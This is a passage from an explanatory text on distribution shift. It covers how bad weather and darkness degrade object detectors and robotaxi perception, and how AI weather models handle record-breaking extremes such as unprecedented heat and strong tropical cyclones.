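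The main problem at night is low light. When a camera collects a hundredth as many photons, the ratio of signal to random noise falls to a tenth. Headlights and street lamps also add bright spots that daytime images don't have. Raindrops on the lens bend light, and wet roads reflect the lamps above them. Snow covers lane markings and curbs.

### What the network receives

Many units in a network's first layer detect edges by subtracting the brightness on one side from the brightness on the other. The subtraction cancels the veil, so an edge response in fog is t times the clear-weather response. Suppose a unit becomes active only when the difference exceeds 0.1. The car's outline produces a difference of 0.20 in clear air but 0.045 at 50 meters in fog, so the unit stays inactive in the fog, much as Zhang and colleagues described for units that depend on brightness. Fog raises the outputs of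 units that average brightness over an area.

Batch normalization, a standard part of convolutional networks, could undo much of this. It treats the outputs of each filter as one channel and rescales every value a in the channel:

z = (a − μ) / σ

During training, μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the current batch of pictures. After training, the network normally uses averages of μ and σ stored during training, so that its output for one picture does not depend on the others in the batch.

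The stored mean and standard deviation describe clear days. A brightness channel might have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in training. In the fog above, at 50 meters, its mean rises to 0.71 and its standard deviation falls to 0.022. Normalizing with the stored statistics then gives z values centered around 3.1 with a spread of 0.22, but the next layer learned from values centered around 0 with a spread of 1. That layer receives a large constant offset and little variation, and its errors pass to the layers after it.

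Recomputing μ and σ on the foggy pictures restores a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. When all objects are at the same distance, this removes the fog's effect on this channel exactly, apart from noise, because fog multiplies every value by t and adds a constant, and normalization cancels both.

However, a road has objects at many distances. If half the scene lies at 10 meters and half at 100, edges keep 74% of their contrast in the near half and 5% in the far half. Dividing both halves by the same standard deviation makes the near edges about 1.4 times as strong as in clear weather and leaves the distant ones at about a tenth of their normal strength. The correction therefore helps least with distant objects, which a fast car has to detect early.

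In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) measured the benefit of recomputing the statistics. They tested networks on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially damaged photographs, and scored each network's errors relative to those of AlexNet, an older network. Recomputing the statistics lowered the score of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from 76.7% to 62.2%, so most of the error remained. But they changed none of the learned weights and needed no labels, so a sizable part of the original loss of accuracy came from outdated statistics.

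Recomputing batch normalization statistics would also be harder in a vehicle than in an experiment with a large test set. Successive frames from one camera look alike, so they give a poor estimate of the mean and variance. The statistics also change with the scene, for example between a crowded street and an empty highway, and recomputing them then removes a real difference. Transformers mostly use layer normalization instead, which computes its statistics from each input and so has no stored statistics that can become outdated.

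### Artificial bad weather

Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, snow, frost, blur and several kinds of noise, to ImageNet's test photographs at five strengths. Each corrupted photograph has an unaltered original, so any difference in accuracy must come from the corruption. Real weather seldom allows such a direct comparison. The simulated weather, however, is crude. The fog, for example, is a cloud-like random pattern laid over the photograph, and it does not hide distant objects more than near ones.

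ImageNet-C is now mainly of historical interest, because it no longer tests what its designers intended. Datasets of hundreds of millions of web photographs include plenty of blurred, noisy, foggy and heavily compressed ones. If a model trained on such a dataset does well on ImageNet-C, we can't tell from the score whether it can handle unfamiliar images or was trained on similar ones.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed *LAION-C* to get around this, using six distortions that should be rare even on the web, such as breaking a picture into a mosaic of other images or covering it with geometric shapes. Current models did considerably worse on these than on the old corruptions, which supports the suspicion that exposure had inflated the earlier scores. But exposure can't fully explain the progress, because the best models matched or beat the best human observers on the new distortions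 too.

The distinction matters less for driving than for theory. Engineers are happy to train a model on fog, as long as the training data include enough of the fog the car will meet. To learn how a model performs when it has seen no fog in training, researchers have to control the training set and test on real weather.

### Detectors trained only on clear days

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (November 2026), Mahin, Das and colleagues trained five object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime pictures from BDD100K, a large collection of American driving footage. These detectors draw a box around each object they find and label it as a car, bus, truck or person. The researchers then tested the detectors, without adjusting them, on 3,563 other clear pictures from BDD100K and on 3,134 pictures of real bad weather and darkness from ACDC, a benchmark recorded in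 Switzerland.

Three of the five detectors (YOLOv8n, YOLOv8m and YOLO11m) belong to the YOLO family, which finds and classifies objects in one pass. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them, and DETR uses a transformer. The measure is mAP50, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. A box counts as right if its class is correct and its overlap with the true box is more than half of the total area the two cover. The score is the unweighted average over the four classes.

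| Detector | mAP50, clear day | Loss in fog | Loss in rain | Loss in snow | Loss at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 0.28 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

The losses are relative to each detector's own clear-day score, and an improvement counts as a loss of zero. All five detectors did worst at night. Faster R-CNN kept the largest share of its accuracy, but YOLO11m was still more accurate on average in the bad conditions (0.51 against 0.45) because its clear-day score was higher. DETR's large losses are weaker evidence, since its clear-day score of 0.28 suggests that 100 passes through the data had not trained it fully. The experiment used only one random seed, so small differences between detectors mean little.

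The equal weighting of classes affects the result more than the choice of detector. The night pictures contain 2,000 cars and 829 people, but only 57 buses and 22 trucks, so half of the night score comes from just 79 objects. The detectors did very badly on these. YOLO11m lost 78% of its accuracy on buses and 91% on trucks, compared with 22% on cars and 35% on people. Averaged over cars and people only, its losses are about 27% at night, 14% in rain, 5% in fog and 4% in snow. Night is still the worst condition by a wide margin, but the loss is half as large, and most of the loss in snow disappears.

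At night, the errors were mainly missed people. When YOLO11m labeled something a person, it was right about as often as by day (74% against 75%), but it found only 36% of the people in the pictures, down from 55%. This fits with weak contrast preventing units from activating, although nobody measured the activations inside the networks. All the YOLO models use batch normalization, so recomputing its statistics on night images might have helped them detect some of the people they missed, but this was not tested.

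Mahin and colleagues also checked calibration, which is whether, for example, boxes given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The average discrepancy for the YOLO models stayed below 3 percentage points in all conditions and was slightly smaller at night than by day. For DETR it grew from 44 to 58 points. The calculation covers only the boxes a detector draws, so the low YOLO figures don't account for objects the models missed completely, such as an undetected pedestrian.

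### Were the foggy scenes easier?

The absence of any accuracy loss in fog is hard to reconcile with the equation unless the fog was thin or the objects were close. With visibility of 500 meters, an object 50 meters away keeps about 74% of its contrast, so a detector might well still find it. The experimenters do not report the visibility in their pictures.

The content of the pictures probably helped the fog scores as well. The foggy test pictures were far less crowded, with fewer than 6 labeled objects each, compared with about 13 in the clear ones. Every detector did better on buses in fog than in clear weather, though the fog set contained only 23 buses, and three of the five also did better on trucks. Those gains offset losses in other categories, such as people, where every detector's accuracy fell by 9% to 13%. Annotators would also have had difficulty drawing a box around a moving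 car that fog hid completely, and if they left such cars out, the detectors were not penalized for missing them.

But the other ACDC sets are about as sparse as the fog set, with 6 or 7 objects per picture, so crowding can't explain why fog reduced accuracy less than rain or night did. The thinness of the fog, the distances and the small number of buses could still explain it. These foggy scenes were easy for the detectors, but thick fog may be harder.

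The clear-weather baseline also comes from a different dataset than the bad-weather test, so the camera, country, vehicles and labeling practice changed along with the weather. Mahin and colleagues say their design isolates the effect of the environment, which seems too strong given these differences. In snow, accuracy fell by 45% to 66% for buses but hardly at all for cars. Snow is an odd explanation for that difference, and Swiss buses looking unlike American ones would explain it at least as well.

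Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool paired each bad-weather picture in ACDC with a clear one from roughly the same place. Testing the detectors on the clear pictures would remove the change of country and camera from the comparison. Testing a second detector, trained on plenty of night pictures, would show how much of the 50% to 63% loss at night comes from missing information.

ACDC's original release had 4,006 bad-condition pictures split about evenly over the four conditions, or roughly 1,000 for rain, but the experiment used 1,661 rain pictures. The experimenters don't explain the difference. If the rain set included some of the clear-weather pictures that ACDC pairs with the rain ones, the true loss in rain would be larger than the table shows.

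### Robotaxis and floods

Vehicles in service have more sensors than these detectors and far more varied training data. They also have to respond to what they detect. On April 20, 2026, an unoccupied robotaxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The vehicle detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to Waymo's filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood, in San Antonio, swept the car away. No one was hurt.

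The vehicle detected the water but rated it only "potentially" impassable. Its planning software chose to slow down when it should have stopped, but the same planning rule might have been good enough if the perception software had judged the depth correctly.

Waymo recalled all 3,791 affected driving systems. On the day of the incident, it had already changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from faster roads when there was a risk of flooding. In a statement carried by Traffic Technology Today, the company said it was limiting access to areas where flash floods might occur and working on further software safeguards. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

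When San Francisco flooded on November 18, 2026, Waymo cars caused the opposite problem by blocking traffic. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that one car stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several others caused traffic jams on flooded streets and that the company suspended its Bay Area service. The San Antonio car should have stopped in front of the flood, but a bystander on Oak Street could not have told whether the car there was applying that sensible rule in an awkward place or its software was unable to make out a passable lane.

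### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers and brakes, but the driver remains responsible. The system relies on cameras alone. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and added software that was supposed to detect when the cameras could no longer see well enough and warn the driver.

NHTSA began investigating that software in October 2024, after four reported crashes. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that covers about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the agency had by then identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed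 more crashes, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

Tesla started work on an improved version of the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. It concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine cases. NHTSA notes that Tesla has also said publicly that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. But if glare saturates the sensor, later processing can't recover what the sensor failed to record, so the claim needs test results.

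In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for such results in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), including the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and the density of the fog if Tesla knows it. The agency also requested all the material behind an internal Tesla document entitled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA gave Tesla until September 23 to answer eight of the questions, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). In early December 2026, the inquiry still appeared to be open, with no recall.

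Under the request, ordinary rain and darkness count as conditions that a vehicle's wipers and headlights can often overcome, so the inquiry focuses on glare, fog and dust. It will therefore provide little information about darkness, which reduced accuracy the most in the detector experiment.

### Why a crash does not identify its cause

In the fog described at the start of this section, a camera system that needs 10% of a car's clear-weather contrast to detect it would first detect a stationary car at ln(10)/0.03, or about 77 meters. With one second to react and firm braking at 7 meters per second squared, a vehicle traveling at 30 meters per second (67 mph) needs about 94 meters to stop, so it would hit the car. At 25 meters per second (56 mph), it needs about 70 meters and would stop in time.

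An investigator could blame the crash on the perception model, since a better one might manage with 5% of the contrast, or on the sensors, since a less noisy camera or a radar could have extended the range. The planner could also have slowed the car, and in a supervised system, an earlier warning could have let the driver take over. Improving any one of these would have prevented the crash, so the investigator can't tell from the crash alone which was at fault. To find out, the investigator has to replay the recorded sensor data with one component changed at a time.

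Even a company with all the logs may not identify a single cause. Another Waymo filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), attributes cars driving at speed in freeway construction zones to wrong priorities, a failure to recognize the zone, or both.

Incident reports are even weaker evidence of distribution shift. Showing that a model fails because the weather differs from its training data requires knowing what was in that data, and neither company's filings describe it. Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes would also require the number of miles driven in similar conditions. NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage by vehicle model and driving mode, but not by weather. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labeling kept it from identifying all the relevant crashes uniformly, so the count of nine may be too low.

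### How Waymo prepares for bad weather

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes how the company prepares its cars for bad weather. The cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, so that one sensor can make up for another's weakness. Heating elements and an automatic cleaning system keep the sensors clear. Waymo reports having driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. It practices loss of traction on closed courses and simulates events too rare to wait for, such as the heavy snow that fell on New Orleans in early 2025.

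The same post gives a total of more than 100 million fully autonomous miles, so less than a thousandth of them were driven in snow. Simulation can make up for some of this shortage, to the extent that simulated snow resembles real snow. The post doesn't give failure rates by condition, which would be the most useful evidence.

Waymo's last step is to set rules for when its cars may operate in local conditions. These rules don't change the model, but they keep it out of situations for which Waymo hasn't validated it. Waymo used them in San Antonio after the April flood. It used them again on November 23, 2026, when it agreed to pause its San Francisco service ahead of heavy rain and exceptionally high tides (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). Timing such a pause well depends on an accurate weather forecast.

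## Forecasting weather more extreme than the historical record

For decades, weather services have forecast the weather by solving the equations of atmospheric motion on a computer. Since 2022, AI models that contain none of these equations have overtaken the best physics-based forecasts on most standard scores. GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, did better on 90% of 1,380 verification targets, according to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 studies. But such scores average over the whole globe and every day of the test period, so a heatwave that breaks the local record hardly affects them. In 2026, researchers reached conflicting conclusions about how well the models forecast record-breaking weather.

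### Learning from four decades of weather

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. It comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and the training data usually start in 1979. FourCastNet, one of the early AI models, takes 20 atmospheric variables on a global grid and predicts the same variables six hours later:

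x(t + 6 h) = M(x(t), θ)

Training adjusts the parameters θ until the predicted states resemble the real ones. To forecast further ahead, the user feeds each output back in as the next input, so a five-day forecast takes 20 six-hour steps. The years 1979 to 2015 provide about 54,000 six-hourly examples, but consecutive examples show nearly the same weather, and there are far fewer separate heatwaves or severe storms.

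The laws of physics are the same in record heat as on an ordinary day, so a record is close to a pure case of covariate shift. A physics-based model uses the same equations beyond the record as within it, although it makes errors of its own, for example with processes too small for its grid. A neural network's predictions beyond its training range depend on how the fitted function happens to continue there, as with the straight line fitted to y = x² in the first section. Messori and colleagues describe an early demonstration from 2019 with the Lorenz-63 system, a small set of equations with chaotic solutions. A neural network reproduced the motion almost perfectly after training on all of it, but did very badly on any part that the experimenters had left out.

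However, a temperature that breaks a local record may still be within the range of a global model's training data. London first reached 40 °C in 2022, but southern Spain had reached it many times before, and the training data covers both places.

### Training without the strongest storms

The most direct test of extrapolation comes from Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" here is an event that is physically possible but stronger than anything in the training data. They created gray swans artificially, by removing strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, which is relatively cheap to train. Their measure of a storm's strength was the air pressure at its center, which is lower in stronger storms. They prepared five training sets:

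- all the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015
- the same data without any moment at which pressure fell below 988 hPa somewhere in the tropics, which removes roughly all storms of Category 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data
- a control set of the same reduced size and seasonal mix that keeps the strong storms
- the full data without strong storms in the Western Pacific
- the full data without strong storms in the North Atlantic

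They trained five networks on each set from different random starting weights, for a total of 25. They tested the networks on all 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that counted as Category 5 in ERA5, meaning a pressure below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Each network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states.

In 2023, for example, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 mph in 24 hours. Almost all the forecasts from the full-data and control networks showed its pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. The networks trained without strong storms all forecast that Lee would weaken at first and then recover slowly, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days. Someone relying on those forecasts would have prepared for a Category 3 storm, and nothing in them would have suggested that they were wrong.

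The other storms followed the same pattern. When the forecast began a day before a storm's pressure fell below 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong storms intensified it for about a day, then almost stopped. When the forecast began a day after, with the starting state already outside the training range, they forecast that the storm would weaken. The control networks did about as well as those trained on the full data, so the smaller training set did not cause these errors.

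Ordinary held-out tests would not have revealed the problem with Category 5 storms. The networks trained without strong storms scored about as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather, weaker storms and storm tracks.

The training data for these networks still included many winter storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa. These storms did not help with tropical cyclones, probably because the two kinds of storm work differently. Heat from condensing water drives a tropical cyclone, and its winds rise steeply as the pressure drops. Winter storms get their energy from temperature contrasts and often have light winds even where the pressure is low.

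Training on strong storms from another ocean helped. The networks trained without strong Western Pacific storms correctly predicted that all 13 Category 5 storms tested there would intensify, and matched the networks trained on the full data for 3 of them. Results in the North Atlantic were similar. These networks generally did worse than the full-data networks, perhaps because they had fewer intense storms to learn from.

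Sun and colleagues also checked whether physical inconsistency could explain the failure. In a real cyclone, the pressure gradient and the rotating wind nearly balance each other. Within about 200 km of the storm's center, forecasts from the networks trained without strong storms violated this balance. Forecasts from the full-data networks violated it about as much, yet those networks could still forecast Category 5 storms. Enforcing the balance might therefore not be enough to fix the failure. Giving strong storms extra weight in training wouldn't work, because the training data contains none.

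### Dubai's rain

On April 16, 2024, Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. In ERA5, 12-hour rainfall averaged over a 100 by 100 km square around the city peaked at 60 mm during the event. The highest value for that square in GraphCast's training data was 33 mm, but the model forecast a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead.

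*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to "translocation", or learning from similar storms in other regions, rather than to extrapolation. The training data contained many storms elsewhere between 20° and 50° north that had the same structure as the Dubai storm and brought as much rain or more. So much moisture had never moved north around Dubai before, but it had in other parts of the hemisphere. FourCastNet seems to have learned in the same way from storms in other oceans.

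GraphCast underestimated rainfall from storms that were extreme even by the standards of the whole hemisphere. Sun and colleagues examined its forecasts for five storms of the same type from 2020 to 2023, each with more than 90 mm of rain in 12 hours. They attribute the underestimates partly to the rarity of such storms and partly to neural networks learning broad patterns more easily than small-scale detail.

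The evidence for translocation is weaker here than in the hurricane experiment, because retraining GraphCast without the similar storms would have taken too much computation. Instead, Sun and colleagues traced which inputs influenced its rain forecast for Dubai, and found some as far away as the Atlantic and the Pacific. This shows that the forecast used distant inputs, but not that the model learned from distant storms. GraphCast could have learned from them in a simpler way, because it applies the same learned functions all over the globe, so training on a storm anywhere can adjust the weights that later produce the forecast for Dubai.

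Training on stronger events elsewhere is also not enough to ensure an accurate forecast. FuXi, another AI model trained on ERA5, predicted the event's timing and location correctly five days ahead but forecast less than 33 mm. ECMWF's physics-based model forecast the event fairly accurately.

### A quarter of a million records

Testing a model on a single event can make it look better or worse than it is. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of every record set in 2018 and 2020. They covered land outside Antarctica and counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than any ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month. In 2020 alone, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can set records in hundreds of neighboring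 cells, so the number of independent events is much lower.

One study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. All four give a single value for each place and time. Over all cases in 2020, the AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than all three AI models at almost every lead time, and its advantage was greatest in short-range forecasts. The results for 2018 were the same.

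The AI models forecast too few records. Their forecasts were also too cool for hot records and too warm for cold records, and these errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the previous record was broken. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the forecasts have an "implicit cap" near the most extreme training value, and that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

### What an average does on record days

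The critics' main objection is that a perfect forecast could show the same growing error. A model trained to minimize squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes, because the average has the lowest expected squared error.

Take a day on which the true forecast distribution is normal with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, in a place where the record is 40 °C. The record is one standard deviation above the mean, so the chance of breaking it is about 16%. An ideal model trained on squared error forecasts 38 °C. If φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability, the average temperature on the days when the record falls is

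38 + 2 · φ(1) / (1 − Φ(1)) ≈ 41 °C

The ideal average is therefore about 3 °C too low on those days and about 0.6 °C too high on the other 84% of days, so the errors cancel overall.

The same forecast is 4.7 °C too low on days above 42 °C and 6.6 °C too low on days above 44 °C. The error grows as the days get hotter, as if the forecasts were capped. The model also never forecasts a record, although about one in six days of this kind sets one. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove that, in general, an ideal average given the same information underpredicts outcomes selected for being extreme, and that raising the threshold can never reduce the underprediction.

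The growing error is therefore not evidence of a cap. But this doesn't explain why HRES did better, which critics tend to overlook. A single physics-based run resembles a random draw from the possible outcomes more than it resembles their average. If HRES's forecasts were only random draws, HRES would forecast about the right number of records, but its forecasts on record days would still average 38 °C, and the randomness would add to the error. In the example, the root-mean-square error on record days is 3.2 °C for the ideal average and 3.8 °C for a random draw.

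The advantage of HRES must therefore have another source. HRES may have information about the day that the AI models lack, it may forecast more extreme values in general, or the comparison may favor it in some other way. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) report in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that during heat records HRES was above the average of ECMWF's ensemble in more than 80% of cases. A random draw from the ensemble would be above the average about half the time, but the higher figure doesn't show whether HRES was better informed or forecasts higher temperatures in general.

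### The check that Zhang and colleagues made

Selecting cases by their outcome is risky. If only the days with records count, a forecaster who predicts a record every day looks excellent. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. To address it, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on cases in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still had smaller errors, though on far fewer cases.

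They also varied the warning threshold, so that a forecast of 38 °C could count as a warning of a 40 °C record. This should remove most of the disadvantage of a model that predicts averages. HRES still raised fewer false alarms than GraphCast when both caught the same share of records.

These answers address the objection about selection well, but they leave open what counts as the true weather. No one measures the temperature in every grid cell, so researchers score forecasts against a reconstruction. For the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed common practice. They scored the AI models against ERA5 and scored HRES against its own analysis, the estimate of the current weather from which each HRES forecast starts.

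Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and scored all the models against both references. The table gives the models' root-mean-square errors in two-day forecasts of the records identified using ERA5.

| Forecast | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against HRES analysis | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
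| GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

For heat, changing only the reference data reverses the ranking. Scoring each model against its own reference data gives errors of 0.87 for HRES and 1.42 for GraphCast, which makes HRES look much better than scoring both against ERA5 would. The reversal also appears among heat records that both models had forecast, so the check by Zhang and colleagues isn't conclusive for heat. For wind, HRES has the smallest error with either reference.

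Zhang and colleagues have a partial reply. They also scored HRES and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the HRES analysis, and HRES again did better. GraphCast's developers had fine-tuned its operational version on those analyses for 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year, so this comparison hardly put GraphCast at a disadvantage. I can't tell from the two papers which single forecast is better for heat, because the answer depends on which reconstruction one trusts.

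### Forecasts with probabilities

Weather services run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, so that they don't have to choose a single value. If 8 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the estimated probability of a new record is 16%. Recent AI models produce ensembles too.

The simplest score for such a probability is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the record is broken and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. In the 38 °C example, a forecast of 16% scores 0.71 on record days and 0.03 on other days, or 0.13 on average. A forecaster who always gives a 100% chance of a record scores 0 on record days but 0.84 on average, so the Brier score over all days doesn't reward exaggeration.

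To judge how far the temperature goes beyond the record r as well, one can add up the same squared error over every threshold above r:

∫ᵣ^∞ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, and the second term is 1 if the actual temperature y is at most z and 0 otherwise. The score is called the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score. As with the Brier score, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities.

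Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, evaluated the same single-value models that Zhang and colleagues had tested. They converted every model's forecasts into probabilities using the same statistical method. GraphCast and FuXi then did better than HRES in most settings, including at record thresholds. A forecast that understates an extreme can evidently still contain the information needed to warn of a record. However, they used the same data for the conversion and the evaluation, so a forecaster working in real time might gain less.

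Wessel and colleagues tested ensemble forecasts of heat over land in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the heat records were above every member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2, an AI ensemble from Google DeepMind. Some such misses are unavoidable. In the 38 °C example, about 12% of the records would be above every member of even a perfect 50-member ensemble. WeatherNext 2's rates are close to that figure, while ECMWF's are far higher.

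A standard statistical correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, closed much of that gap by reducing the share of records above every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble to 9–16%. The correction improved the Brier score for records three days ahead by only 14%, while WeatherNext 2 improved it by 24%.

These results also depend on the reference data. They compare forecasts with the HRES analysis, which WeatherNext 2's developers had used to fine-tune it. Against ERA5, its advantage was inconsistent. Wessel and colleagues therefore checked the forecasts against observations from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 again beat ECMWF's ensemble on record-breaking weather, by 10% three days ahead and 19% three and a half days ahead. The HRES analysis and ERA5 both use station data, so this test isn't fully independent, but it is the best available answer to the dispute over which reference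 to use.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind. In forecasts two days ahead, all four beat ECMWF's ensemble on the threshold-weighted score, by 18–34% for heat records and 34–41% for cold records. At ten days, the gains shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold.

A model can score better without better forecasting the records that occur. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain on heat two days ahead came from cases where no record occurred and it gave a record a lower probability. Reducing false alarms is useful, but most people would not call it forecasting unprecedented heat. For cold far beyond the record, however, all four AI ensembles did better on the events that occurred.

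### Wind and tropical cyclones

The case for AI models is weaker for wind. Three of the four AI ensembles beat ECMWF's ensemble by 16–19% on record-breaking winds two days ahead, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. Ten days ahead and well beyond the record, only one of them still beat ECMWF's on both scores.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) examined 178 tropical cyclones. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast location better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 whose tracks could be compared. This is weak evidence about whether FGN can extrapolate, because cyclones are steered by large-scale winds that are not rare. FourCastNet could forecast tracks even when it had not been trained on strong storms.

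Peak winds are a better test. FGN and GenCast still predicted peak winds that were too low, while those in ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the HRES analysis. Peak winds in ERA5 are even lower, so the models may have learned to predict weak winds from their training data. If so, the error would remain even for storms well inside the training range. The models' winds and pressures did vary together realistically, with a rank correlation of −0.83 for FGN and −0.88 in the HRES analysis.

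### What survives of the extrapolation claim

The objections from October do not undermine the hurricane experiment. The control networks and the networks trained without strong storms had the same training objective and were tested on the same 20 storms, so neither averaging nor selection by outcome can explain why only the control networks forecast Category 5. It is still uncertain how far the result applies to newer models. Wessel and colleagues suggest retraining models without extreme events to find out, and say that their own results do not rule out limits to extrapolation.

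The broader claim that AI models fail on weather that breaks local records no longer holds for heat. In London on July 19, 2022, the temperature exceeded every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, even those made 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles still gave substantial probability to values near it. But a model might forecast a local record like this one by translocation. None of the October studies separated such records from weather unprecedented anywhere in the training data, so they do not contradict the hurricane experiment.

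Messori and colleagues still conclude that physics-based models forecast record-breaking weather better, but they call the evidence narrow. Their review covers only journal articles, which excludes the October replies, and almost all the studies of records in it tested models that predict a single value. One case in the review suggests that AI models can predict part of an unprecedented event from what they learned about ordinary ones. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the US High Plains and temperatures fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's timing better than physics-based models did, perhaps because they had learned how fast such fronts usually move, but they failed to reproduce its extreme temperature contrast.

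Forecasters can combine machine learning with physics-based models. For the July 2023 floods in North China, researchers fed Pangu-Weather's forecast of the large-scale weather into a regional physics-based model, which computed the local rain. This combination gave useful forecasts of where 400 mm of rain would fall up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when a physics-based global model supplied the large-scale weather.

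## Relationships that change over time

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), the probability of an output y given an input x. A model that learned the old relationship perfectly then gives wrong answers even for inputs it has seen many times. The words in a spam email, the habits of shoppers and the codes in hospital records can all come to mean something new, and trading signals in financial markets become less predictive. Weather forecasting is one of the few prediction tasks that rest on fixed laws. An AI weather model can learn about Pacific storms from Atlantic ones because the same physics applies to both.

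### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

Concept shift can be sudden, gradual or recurring.

Sudden changes often come from a new rule or an emergency such as a pandemic. On October 1, 2015, US hospitals switched from ICD-9 diagnosis codes to ICD-10. E878 stands for a complication of surgery in ICD-9, but many databases leave out the decimal point, so it is also how they store the ICD-10 code E87.8, a disorder of the body's salts and fluids. A model trained on older records would make predictions for patients with this disorder as if they had a complication of surgery.

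Language and fashion tend to change gradually. For example, the phrase "neural network attack" was once popular mainly in computer security papers but slowly became more common in machine learning papers (Yao, Choi and colleagues, *Wild-Time*, 2022).

In a recurring change, an earlier relationship returns, often with the seasons. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) found that the errors of some models predicting flight delays and patients' waiting times rose and fell over a 365-day cycle, even though the data showed no obvious seasonal pattern.

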